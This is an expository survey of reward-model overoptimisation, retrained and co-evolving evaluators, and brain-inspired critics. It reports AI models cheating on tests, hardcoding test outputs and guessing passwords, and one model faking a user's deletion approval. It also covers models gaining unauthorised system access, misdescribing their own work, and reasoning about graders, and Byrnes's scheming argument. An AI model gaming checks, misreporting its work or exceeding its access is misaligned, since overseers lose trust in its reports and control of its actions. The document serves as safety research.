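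gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two parts, one about how far the policy moves from its starting point and one about the data. Under the starting policy, answers at least z standard deviations above average have a probability of roughly e^(−z²/2). Making the policy produce them reliably therefore requires a KL divergence of about z²/2 nats from the starting policy, so a divergence of K nats allows an improvement of about √(2K) standard deviations. Two nats allow an improvement of 2 standard deviations and eight nats allow 4, so each further improvement of the same size requires a larger increase in divergence than the last.

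The formal version of this half starts from an inequality that holds for every positive number t:

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, which makes it σ√(2K).

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given question. The comparisons reveal nothing about the other answers, so on average those are no better than a random pick. At best, the policy finds the best of the 2pM relevant answers, and the best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

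Suppose p is 1%. With 10,000 comparisons, about 200 of the compared answers are relevant to each question, and the ceiling is 3.3 standard deviations, reached at about 5.3 nats. With a million comparisons, the ceiling is 4.5 standard deviations, reached at about 9.9 nats. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by little more than a third. Doubling the data extends the useful distance by only log 2, or 0.69 nats.

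Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy's gain can come within a factor of √2 of this limit when M and K are large. To achieve this, annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking of those answers, and the policy chooses the best relevant one.

The theory assumes that knowing one answer is good gives no information about any other. Real reward models generalise between answers, because they learn features such as accuracy that also apply to answers nobody has compared. Experiments are needed to test whether the formula describes these models.

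A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each, the researchers recorded the highest average gold score that selecting answers with each proxy could achieve.

They then measured how well different formulas fitted these peaks using R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. With clean labels, the square root of log M had an R² of 97% to 99%. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M had an R² of only 57%, and the square root of M had 80%. With noisy labels, about a third of which contradicted the gold scores, the predicted formula's R² fell to around 95% or 96%.

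The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is very good, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit almost as well with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, the square root fit significantly better. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed, so the formula seems to work even when its assumptions aren't fully met.

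In the ideal case that the proof considers, moving the policy further than the data can support is useless but harmless, because the proxy correctly accounts for all the uncertainty the data leave. Actual reward models don't do this, which is why the gold scores of Gao and colleagues fell instead of levelling off. The experiment also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, and its gold scores came from a model rather than people.

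The ceiling holds for any method of fitting the reward model, provided that engineers chose the comparisons without knowing how good the answers were. This condition fails if they collect new comparisons after seeing what the policy has learned to do.

### Tests, checkers and judges

Neither formula covers a program that checks answers. DeepSeek's R1-Zero kept improving against fixed rules, but a capable policy may find a way to pass a check without doing the rest of the job. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule that checks only the final answer rewards a correct guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound derivation. Policies can also exploit the biases of a language-model judge or interfere with the tests and logs that produce the score.

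METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found frontier models exploiting tests they could see, reusing stored answers, and interfering with the timer that measured their programs' speed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in AI evaluation, describes these cases.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the model and the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tools and multi-step tasks with opportunities to cheat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated, GPT-4o cheated in 0.9% of cases, and R1-Zero cheated in 13.9%. R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in its harder versions.

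DeepSeek-V3, from the same family as R1-Zero, cheated in only 0.6% of cases. Long training against fixed checks may therefore have taught R1-Zero to exploit them. However, R1-Zero also skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers, and that fine-tuning could have made it behave better. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison as suggestive and advises against concluding that larger models generally cheat more.

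Coding agents seem much more likely to cheat when faulty tests can reject an honest solution. *EvilGenie* (2025) gave programming problems to three commercial coding agents and checked, among other things, for programs that contained the expected test results instead of computing them. On clear problems, the agents did this at rates of 0%, 0.7% and 2.1%. On ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some solutions that the instructions allowed, the rates were 22%, 33% and 44%. These last figures are all multiples of a ninth, so there were probably few ambiguous problems, but the difference is large enough to suggest a real effect.

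Difficulty has a similar effect. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), eight models attempted twenty programming tasks three times each. More models tended to try cheating on the harder tasks, and none tried it on two of the easiest. The paper concludes from its tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer have the problem that users reported with earlier ones.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text-based games and found that a model's cheating in one setting did not predict its cheating in another. Models exploited some loopholes much more than others of the same kind, partly because some were easier to find. *EvilGenie* found that cheating had declined in successive Anthropic reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that the newer models cheat on harder tasks instead.

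### What Anthropic found in its own training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, describes the model's behaviour during training, which benchmarks of finished models don't measure. Another Claude model read samples of the training episodes and flagged those in which the policy looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials.

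In a large group of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. The models tried to cheat far more often than that. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, they all tried in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

The low rate of rewarded cheating matters because reward strengthens behaviour, but 0.06% would still mean 600 episodes of rewarded cheating in a run of a million. The figures also depend on a language model recognising the cheating, and some of the attempts may have been defensible in context.

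Tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen were a bigger problem. Some began at a login page, but the instructions didn't include a password. A model that guessed the password could continue and earn the reward, so training encouraged guessing. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and found that around half either rewarded some form of cheating or had a loophole that a model could reach. It removed them from future runs until it could improve them.

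Anthropic had tested new environments for loopholes before using them, but with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the loopholes Mythos 5.1 later found. It also hadn't rechecked the older environments after improving its tests. A fixed check can therefore become unreliable in a way that neither formula describes. The correct answer and the check stay the same, but the policy becomes capable of getting around the check.

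Gao and colleagues left deliberate manipulation out of their analysis because the policies of 2022 weren't capable of it. Current models do at least reason about the evaluator. At the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 wrote about being graded in most of the longer coding episodes, although the instructions mentioned no grader. The rate stayed fairly steady during training. It was lower, around 5%, in the environments that train for good conduct, where a model that acts to satisfy the grader would be more worrying. Anthropic believes that most of these episodes didn't involve gaming.

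Telling a model not to cheat helps to some extent. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of coding problems that had no honest solution, and on 20% when an instruction warned against it. On impossible computer-use tasks, the same kind of instruction reduced the model's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but the rate for the older Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 24% to 31.6%.

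Comparable figures from other laboratories are scarce. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The flags cover more than cheating on tests, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's rates.

Measured rates of cheating have also become harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53%.

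Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best, about 30%. But Fable 5.2 misdescribed some of its own solutions, and it exploited weaknesses in the scoring of a speed-optimisation task that wasn't designed as a trap. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison with and without the extra sentence comes from a single task. If the findings hold up, a low cheating rate on obvious traps is weak evidence of how a model will behave on tasks with subtler loopholes.

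Anthropic's own audit of the same model provides similar evidence. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the system card for Mythos 5.2, which shares its network with Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's analysis of the network's internal activity indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected one of its choices. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

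### From cheating to other misconduct

A policy that learns to exploit a loophole in its evaluator may also start to behave differently elsewhere, so repairing each loophole as engineers find it may not be enough. Anthropic published a study in November 2025 on broader misalignment in models that had learned to hack their rewards, and the risk of such misalignment has since become one of the main reasons for concern about fixed evaluators.

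Wang and colleagues suggest how cheating might spread. A policy that finds shortcuts in many tasks may learn what the shortcuts have in common, which is that the evaluator is separate from the task and often easier to satisfy. This lesson applies wherever there is an evaluator, including a human supervisor. Their survey cites recent studies suggesting that a policy that learns to hack its reward can go on to hide its intentions and pretend to share its trainers' goals, and that some of this behaviour survives later safety training. The studies give stronger evidence that cheating can spread than that it spreads for this reason.

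The password guessing in Anthropic's training is a more modest example. Anthropic built new computer-use tasks that had never rewarded guessing, and Mythos 5.1 still tried to guess the login details every time. In about 20% of attempts, it took more drastic steps to get past the login page. On other unfamiliar tasks, it cheated in some way about 15% of the time.

Anthropic concludes that the habit spread from the tasks that had rewarded it. That is plausible, but every other Claude model on the market also guessed passwords in all of its attempts. Without a model that had never trained on the faulty tasks for comparison, it's hard to know how much of the behaviour came from those tasks and how much from a general tendency to persist at tasks.

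Models in real use also occasionally pass a check without doing what the check was for. While monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found a case in which the model needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and satisfied the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. Such attempts to get around restrictions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and they served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own.

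More serious incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests during the summer of 2026, when Claude models running without their usual cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. One would expect training that rewards results, however the model obtains them, to produce the second fault. But Anthropic was still investigating when it published this account and had not traced the incidents to rewarded cheating.

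## What happens when the reward model is updated along with the policy

When a policy learns to exploit its reward model, engineers can collect judgements of the policy's new answers and retrain the reward model. An early and influential version of learning from human preferences kept updating the reward model throughout the policy's training. Freezing the reward model probably became standard because it is simpler and cheaper.

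### From video clips to weekly retraining

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. The policy learned from the reward model's predictions while people compared clips of its behavior and the reward model trained on all their comparisons so far. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged robot could do backflips, although nobody had written a reward function for them.

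In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of spreading them out. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and the policy maximised that part. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same few shots. Early in training, the policy probably missed many balls and hit few winning shots, so the clips from that stage contained little information about how to win.

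A reward that keeps changing causes its own problems. Christiano and colleagues chose learning algorithms that can handle a changing reward, and for the robots they also had to adjust how much the policy explored. For Atari, they trained the reward model for a while before the policy began to learn, because a policy that starts with an untrained reward model may learn behavior that it never unlearns.

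Anthropic applied the idea to chatbots. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little training data. The researchers therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from their best policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained a new reward model and policy. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a roughly weekly cycle.

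To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings but different reward models. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, split evenly between early, intermediate and recent models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model.

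Retraining didn't make the reward model fully reliable, though. It agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between early models' answers but only 67% of comparisons between the newest models' answers, which were harder to tell apart. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies also didn't match its predictions. Chaudhari and colleagues call repeated retraining effective but expensive and slow.

### Four rounds of retraining

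Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the process under controlled conditions. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judges. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model chose between them. A new 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from these choices, and a 410-million-parameter policy then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. The researchers ran four rounds and repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

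They varied what each round inherited from earlier ones:

- The new reward model could train on the latest comparisons only, on all the comparisons so far, or on a sample from every round that kept the total constant.
- The policy could train against the latest reward model, the average or the lowest of all the reward models' scores, or a single network whose weights were the average of theirs.
- The policy could start from where it had finished the previous round, from the original fine-tuned policy, or from a blend of the previous round's starting and finishing weights.

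Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance if the policy had restarted from the original, regardless of how the researchers combined the data.

Using all the comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage came from having more data, since the pool had grown to four rounds' worth. But reward models trained only on the latest comparisons also did much better than first-round models trained on the same number, so fresh comparisons help even when there are no more of them. Combining old reward models gave no clear benefit at first, though with a larger proxy of 160 million parameters, using their average or lowest score did almost as well by the fourth round as pooling the data.

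For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Average scores showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, and in every round the two diverged again once the policy was far from its starting point.

Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the bad behaviour it had learned from the old reward model, and its answers had become less varied, which left less room for improvement. It overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. The blended policies improved steadily on average but couldn't recover from the worst early runs. But restarting discards what the policy has learned in each round and keeps only the comparisons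 and the better reward model.

Gao and colleagues estimated large gains from changing reward models during training, but they assumed that the policy could continue from where it was. In this experiment, continuing was the worst option. Continuing might work better if engineers stopped each round before the policy overoptimised.

This result complicates the comparison with brains because a brain can't use the most robust method. A person can't return to age three with an adult's critic. But a brain's critic doesn't go 6,000 steps between corrections, so bad habits may have less time to form.

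Wolf and colleagues also considered whether repeated retraining eventually reaches a stable point. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it, and then retraining it on that policy's answers, gives the same reward model back. A known theorem guarantees steady progress towards a stable reward model, but only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a very different answer score highest.

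### Cooper: an update at every step

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, updated the reward model at every training step instead of between rounds. Their reward model has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a mathematics problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for whether the solution is correct. Each step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem.
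2. The reward model scores them, and GRPO uses the scores to update the policy.
3. A rule-based program called Math-Verify compares the solutions with the reference answer, and the system picks one that passes as a good example.
4. A language model rewrites the good example so that it reaches a wrong answer. If Math-Verify still accepts the result, the model tries again.
5. The reward model trains on the pair with the usual loss for comparisons, as if a person had preferred the good example.

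If the system can't find a valid pair for a problem, it skips the reward model's update for that problem.

The method relies on the checker's high precision and can tolerate its lower recall. In a test on mathematical answers, Math-Verify accepted 360, of which 345 were correct, so its precision was 96%. But 549 answers were correct in total, so its recall was only 63%. It often rejects correct answers that are in an unexpected format. This is a serious fault when the checker is used as a reward, because the policy gets no credit for many correct solutions. It matters much less when the system needs only one reliable good example per problem.

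The bad examples are less certain to be wrong. Of the 738 answers that Math-Verify rejected in the same test, 204 were correct, so a rejection is fairly weak evidence that a rewritten solution is wrong. The method relies mostly on the language model following its instruction to introduce a mistake.

Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with the same reward model kept frozen and with Math-Verify as the only reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as percentages of problems solved:

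| Reward | GSM8K | SVAMP | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Math Odyssey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 74.10 | 84.60 | 54.63 | 20.17 | 39.33 | 54.57 |
| Math-Verify alone | 76.44 | 87.26 | 57.55 | 23.33 | 42.83 | 57.48 |
| Frozen reward model | 30.78 | 72.04 | 29.70 | 1.43 | 11.89 | 29.17 |
| Cooper | 77.02 | 87.65 | 58.05 | 23.22 | 44.17 | 58.02 |

The averages here are calculated from the paper's five columns. The paper reports averages of 38.91 for the frozen reward model and 54.93 for the untrained policy, but neither matches its own benchmark figures. The collapse was therefore worse than it appears from the paper's headline number.

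Around step 120, rewards from the frozen model jumped to nearly 1.0 while the policy's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%. The table's 29.70% presumably comes from later in the run. When the reward model was updated, the average reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. A second small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, followed the same pattern, averaging 24.80% with the frozen reward model and 42.69% with Cooper.

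During Cooper's training, the reward model's accuracy on a standard test of answer checking stayed within half a point of 89.7%. The frozen version had scored 89.4% on the same test before the policy learned to exploit it. Test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model can withstand a policy that is optimising against it.

Cooper's advantage over Math-Verify alone was much smaller, 0.54 points on Qwen and 0.50 on Llama. Differences of this size could easily change in another run. The updates kept the reward model from failing, but using Math-Verify, a simple fixed checker, also avoided the collapse. Math-Verify also supplied the information for the updates, so the experiment doesn't show that a reward model can stay accurate just by continuing to learn.

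### Where the correction comes from

An update moves an evaluator towards its training labels, so the effect depends on where the labels come from. Suppose a reward model overrates flattering answers by 0.2, and each update moves its scores halfway to the labels. If the labels come from people who aren't swayed by flattery, the error falls to 0.1 and then 0.05. If they come from the reward model itself, the labels contain the same error, which stays at 0.2 however many updates there are.

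If a share q of the labels comes from outside and the rest from the reward model, each update multiplies the model's error by 1 − q/2. When q is 10%, halving the error takes about 14 updates, and the policy can exploit the error in the meantime.

Experiments with no outside signal often fail in this way. *Co-RL* (2026) reports tests of several methods in which a model supplies its own reward. One method rewarded the answer that the model gave most often. Training increasingly reinforced wrong majority answers, and performance eventually collapsed. Similarly, in *URPO*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge answers as well as write them. The model scored 62.4 on a test of judgement when trained without preference data, and about 85 when trained with it.

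In the method proposed in *Co-RL*, two models from different developers supply each other's rewards. Training stayed stable, and both models finished about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500 than with the majority method. Each model gets a signal from the other, but the pair gets none from outside. This seems to work because the two models make different mistakes, since neither could correct a mistake they shared. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside information can settle on the same shortcuts.

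A less clear-cut case is *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent. They were concerned that a policy's answers become more alike as it improves, until a general rubric scores them all the same. So in their system, a generator reads a set of answers and writes yes-or-no criteria to distinguish them, and a frozen language model applies the criteria.

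Training rewards the generator for criteria that some answers meet and others don't. If a share p of the answers meets a criterion, the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of them meet it and 0 when all of them do. This reward is the same whether the better half or the worse half meets the criterion, so "mentions the side effects" and "omits the side effects" would receive the same reward. The researchers therefore added a second reward for criteria that correctly order other answers, which came from a public dataset of ranked answers.

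They then tested whether the generator needs to be retrained as the policy changes. After training each once, they trained the generator again on the new policy's answers and used it to train the policy a second time. The policy improved more on all four writing benchmarks than it did with the old generator. Training the generator further on the original policy's answers sometimes made it worse, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

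Adding the ranked answers to the other reward raised the generator's average score across six tests of judgement only slightly, from 56.9% to 58.1%. With the ranked answers alone, it averaged 52.7%. The untrained generator averages about 38%, so training with only the other reward improved it by about 19 percentage points without any new information about which answers were better.

Part of this improvement may come from breaking ties. The untrained generator scored 36.4% on a test with two options, which is worse than guessing and suggests that ties counted as errors. Criteria that separated answers at random would raise such a score, but only to about 50%, and the generator trained without ranked answers reached between 56% and 72% on the four two-option tests. The frozen language model could already distinguish better answers from worse ones to some extent, and better criteria probably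 made use of that ability. One round of training also gives errors little time to build up, so the result doesn't show that ranked answers would be unnecessary in a long run.

An outside signal can also lack information the reward model needs. For harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but very little about what makes an answer excellent. Some early policies responded to almost any sign of unhappiness by recommending therapy. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because a flat refusal already did well on them. The researchers reduced the problem by training the policy on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask people to pick the best answer instead.

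### Controlling when the evaluator changes

Several systems from 2026 restrict the evaluator's updates so that the evaluator doesn't mislead the policy while still learning. *ARCO* (2026) trains an agent and an evaluator on the same attempts at a task. For the first few passes through the data, the agent learns only from whether it succeeded, which gives the evaluator time to improve. After that, the agent learns from the evaluator's scores for individual steps instead. According to *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, these scores must add up to the task's final outcome. This limits the total credit the evaluator can assign, though it could still credit the wrong steps.

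The survey also describes a method that updates the reward model only when several critics agree on which piece of behaviour is better, and another that updates a critic only if using its feedback improved the policy. Agreement is the weaker safeguard because critics with similar training can make the same error. Improvement in the policy is better evidence if something other than the critic measures it.

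The timing of updates also matters. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training the rubrics that score it, and switches when the pattern of rewards indicates that a change is due. Switching on a fixed schedule or at random made both the policy and the rubrics worse. Even with the better timing, about a quarter of the groups of answers gave the policy nothing to learn from. In a related system with a fixed schedule, this happened mostly because all the answers in a group scored near the top.

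### Training the reward model against the policy

Engineers can also use the policy to search for the reward model's mistakes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the two as opponents in a game. In each round, the reward model trains on all the human data collected so far, and a policy then finds the behaviour that the reward model scores most highly. The aim is to keep the reward model accurate on the answers of the policy that trains against it, as well as on typical ones. This also helps engineers choose which answers to show people, because an error that no policy would exploit does less damage.

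Wang and colleagues describe a version called APO, which alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model without needing new human labels at every step. This makes it much cheaper, but a high score can mean either that the policy has found a loophole or that it has written a very good answer. The reward model needs other evidence to tell these apart. If it simply learned to give lower scores to whatever the latest policy produced, it could penalise real improvements.

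### What a frozen evaluator protects against

A policy can exploit a frozen reward model but can't change it. If the reward model keeps learning from judgements of the policy's answers, the policy's current answers affect how its later ones are rewarded. A sufficiently capable policy could then try to influence its evaluator instead of doing the task well. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) studies the broader problem of agents that interfere with the source of their own rewards.

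For example, suppose a chatbot answers one question before its reward model is retrained and one after. A careful answer scores 1.0 both times. A smooth, overconfident answer scores only 0.9 at first, but it persuades the annotators that confidence is a sign of expertise, and such answers score 1.5 after retraining. If training credits each answer only with its own score, it favours the careful answer in the first round. If it maximises total reward across both rounds, it favours the overconfident answer, since 0.9 plus 1.5 is 2.4 and two careful answers total only 2.0.

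Ordinary RLHF credits each answer only for its own score, so it doesn't directly reward this kind of planning. Restarting from the original policy also removes much of what an earlier policy had learned. The danger is greater for a system that learns continuously over a long period, or for a policy that understands its training well enough to use it to pursue its own goals.

A policy can affect its evaluator's data without any such plan. It determines which answers people compare, and reinforcement learning tends to make those answers less varied. If a policy stops expressing uncertainty, for instance, the new comparisons will contain few answers that express it, and the reward model will learn little about when uncertainty is appropriate. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this by collecting answers from several versions of the policy at once. Keeping old comparisons in the training data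 should help for the same reason. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Meta did this for its Llama 2 models, retaining 1.5 million public comparisons throughout.

Freezing an evaluator also makes it easier to audit. SEAL, a method from Wang and colleagues, uses regression to estimate how much a positive tone, neat formatting and other features add to a reward model's scores. If the audit finds that a cheerful tone is worth half a point, that stays true for the whole run, and engineers can correct it before training the policy. An evaluator that changes at every step may lose that bias or acquire a new one by the next day. Its scores are also harder to compare over time, because a rise could mean that the answers improved or that the scoring changed.

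Audits can miss flaws in a reward model. In the Cooper experiment, the frozen reward model passed a standard test and then failed badly in training. Freezing a judge also doesn't stop the answers it reads from fooling it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that a policy learned to hack its reward by praising itself. The developers made part of the reward depend on a rule-based check of correctness, which praise can't affect.

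Retraining the reward model in rounds is a compromise between freezing it and updating it constantly. Engineers can audit each new version before using it, look for signs that the policy has skewed the new comparisons, and go back to an earlier version if necessary. But the policy can still exploit anything they missed for a whole round.

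## Whether it matters that evaluator and learner share one network

Retraining keeps a reward model up to date, but it remains a separate network that reads the policy's finished text. A brain's critic is both up to date and internal, because it uses the same learned concepts that the rest of the brain uses to think and plan. An evaluator can have either property without the other, though it's easy to credit one with the benefits of the other.

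| | Fixed | Keeps learning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the learner | The usual RLHF reward model | Cooper's reward model; a parent |
| Uses the learner's own concepts | A detector with fixed weights that reads the learner's internal activity | The brain's critic; a policy that grades its own answers, as in DeepSeek-V4 |

A reward model often starts from the same language model as the policy, so the two networks at first represent text in much the same way. They then train separately, and neither receives the other's updates. If the policy learns a new way to hide a gap in an argument, that concept isn't passed to the reward model. Even at the start, when their concepts are similar, the reward model has no access to the internal activity that produced an answer.

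### How an evaluator can improve without learning

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Byrnes suggests a toy model of desire as a weighted sum of beliefs:

score of a plan = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

Each b is how strongly the plan activates a concept in the person's picture of the world, and each w is how good or bad the brain rates that concept.

Suppose a teenager is about to post a joke about a classmate. In her network, the concept "my friends laugh" has a weight of +1, and "someone suffers" has a weight of −2. At first the plan activates only the first concept, at full strength, so it scores 1. Then she hears that the classmate's father is in hospital. The plan now also activates the second concept at 0.8, and the score falls to 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The evaluation improved because her beliefs became more accurate, even though her weights didn't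 change. A separate reward model whose training data didn't include this situation might have needed new comparisons to score the plan correctly.

Byrnes uses a spider to explain how reward itself, not just predicted reward, could depend on beliefs. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that the genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that someone only has reason to think is nearby. If only a visible spider triggered a penalty, a frightened person could feel better by closing their eyes. A critic might at first predict a penalty for the hidden spider because of its resemblance to a visible one, but it would unlearn that prediction as the penalty repeatedly failed to follow.

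His solution is a predictor that sits before the reward instead of after it, like the thought assessors in his two-subsystem model. It learns which concepts go with the innate reaction to spiders. A hidden spider activates many of the same concepts as a visible one, so the predictor triggers a real penalty and the critic doesn't unlearn anything. The same arrangement lets a person receive a reward just by thinking. For example, someone feels pleased on realising that a puzzling remark from an hour ago was a compliment.

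In the case of compassion, Byrnes thinks the evaluator is internal but stops updating much of the time. The brain has innate detectors for faces, voices and human touch, and these train a model that recognises other people. When no one is present, the model's learning rate drops to zero, but it still responds to thoughts. This is why a person can feel bad about the suffering of a friend who lives abroad. If the model kept learning while the friend was away, it would gradually stop responding to thoughts of her, because they would never coincide with a face or a voice. People might then learn to betray absent friends.

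If this account is right, compassion depends on the evaluator being internal and would weaken if the evaluator were always up to date. But Byrnes calls the account oversimplified, and there is little direct evidence for it. One commenter on his 2026 post accepts that the brain might read its own model of the world for spatial tasks, but doubts that it does so for anything as complicated as caring about other people's mental states.

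### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the outside world. The name comes from the school of psychology that tried to explain animals without mentioning thoughts or feelings. A video game score is behaviorist, and so is a reward model, because its input is only the finished text. By this definition, a policy that grades its own finished answers also uses a behaviorist reward. The same network writes and grades the answers, so the grader may have all the knowledge used to write them, but the grade still depends only on the finished text.

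He thinks the human drives behind sympathy, pride and following norms are different, because they depend partly on what a person is thinking. He imagines an all-powerful being offering him a button that would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens, too far away ever to affect him, and get his spouse a small bubble tea. Nobody would ever find out. He wouldn't press it, because he would know about the aliens, and the thought would feel as real and immediate as a stubbed toe. An AI with a behaviorist reward gets no such feeling, and it isn't penalized if no one notices what it did.

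In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes builds on his point about penalties for lying and argues that training a sufficiently capable AI in this way will eventually produce one that hides its intentions and waits for a chance to misbehave. Suppose breaking a rule gains 1 point and a supervisor who notices takes away 5. If the supervisor notices 90% of violations, breaking the rule loses 3.5 points on average. At 99%, it loses 3.95. But a violation that the supervisor cannot detect gains 1 point in both cases. An AI that can tell which violations will go undetected has reason to learn "follow the rule unless nobody will notice". Better supervision gives it fewer chances to learn this, but does not change what it learns from them.

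Paul Christiano, who led the experiments with video clips, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about reward functions that get smarter in parallel with the agent. Byrnes accepts that capable assistants could stop an AI from sliding gradually from small deceptions into large ones, but he thinks they would still miss something, so the AI would come to want what it could get away with. He doesn't think traps solve the problem either. A prisoner who has tried and failed to escape several times still wants to leave, and he will walk out if a riot empties the prison and the front door is open.

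The argument seems stronger as a warning than as a prediction, because it requires an AI to come across undetected violations often enough to learn from them, and then to generalise from small ones to serious ones. Byrnes says that today's RLHF doesn't create this danger on the same scale, because language models get most of their abilities from imitating text and engineers limit how far reinforcement learning can change them. He is more worried about large amounts of training on verifiable rewards.

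Rewards for thoughts can also be unsafe, even though they aren't behaviorist. Curiosity, for example, rewards an agent for encountering something new to it, so the reward depends on what the agent already knows. Byrnes thinks curiosity makes an AI harder to align. When a commenter asked whether his pessimism should extend to any imperfect reward for thoughts, he agreed that it applies to at least some of them.

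### Why a brain might not learn to fool itself

If an evaluator reads a learner's thoughts, the learner may change them to get a better score. The AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz have warned engineers not to train a language model against a detector of bad thoughts, which Mowshowitz calls "the most forbidden technique." The training may reduce bad thoughts, but it may also teach the model to have them in a form the detector misses.

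Byrnes agrees with them about language models but thinks the brain largely avoids the problem by keeping beliefs and desires separate. In the joke example, a reward can change the weights, such as the −2 on someone suffering. It doesn't directly change the 0.8, which comes from the part of the brain that learns by predicting what will happen. In a language model, one training signal can change both. Training could reduce the 0.8 to zero, and the score would return to 1 without the classmate feeling any better.

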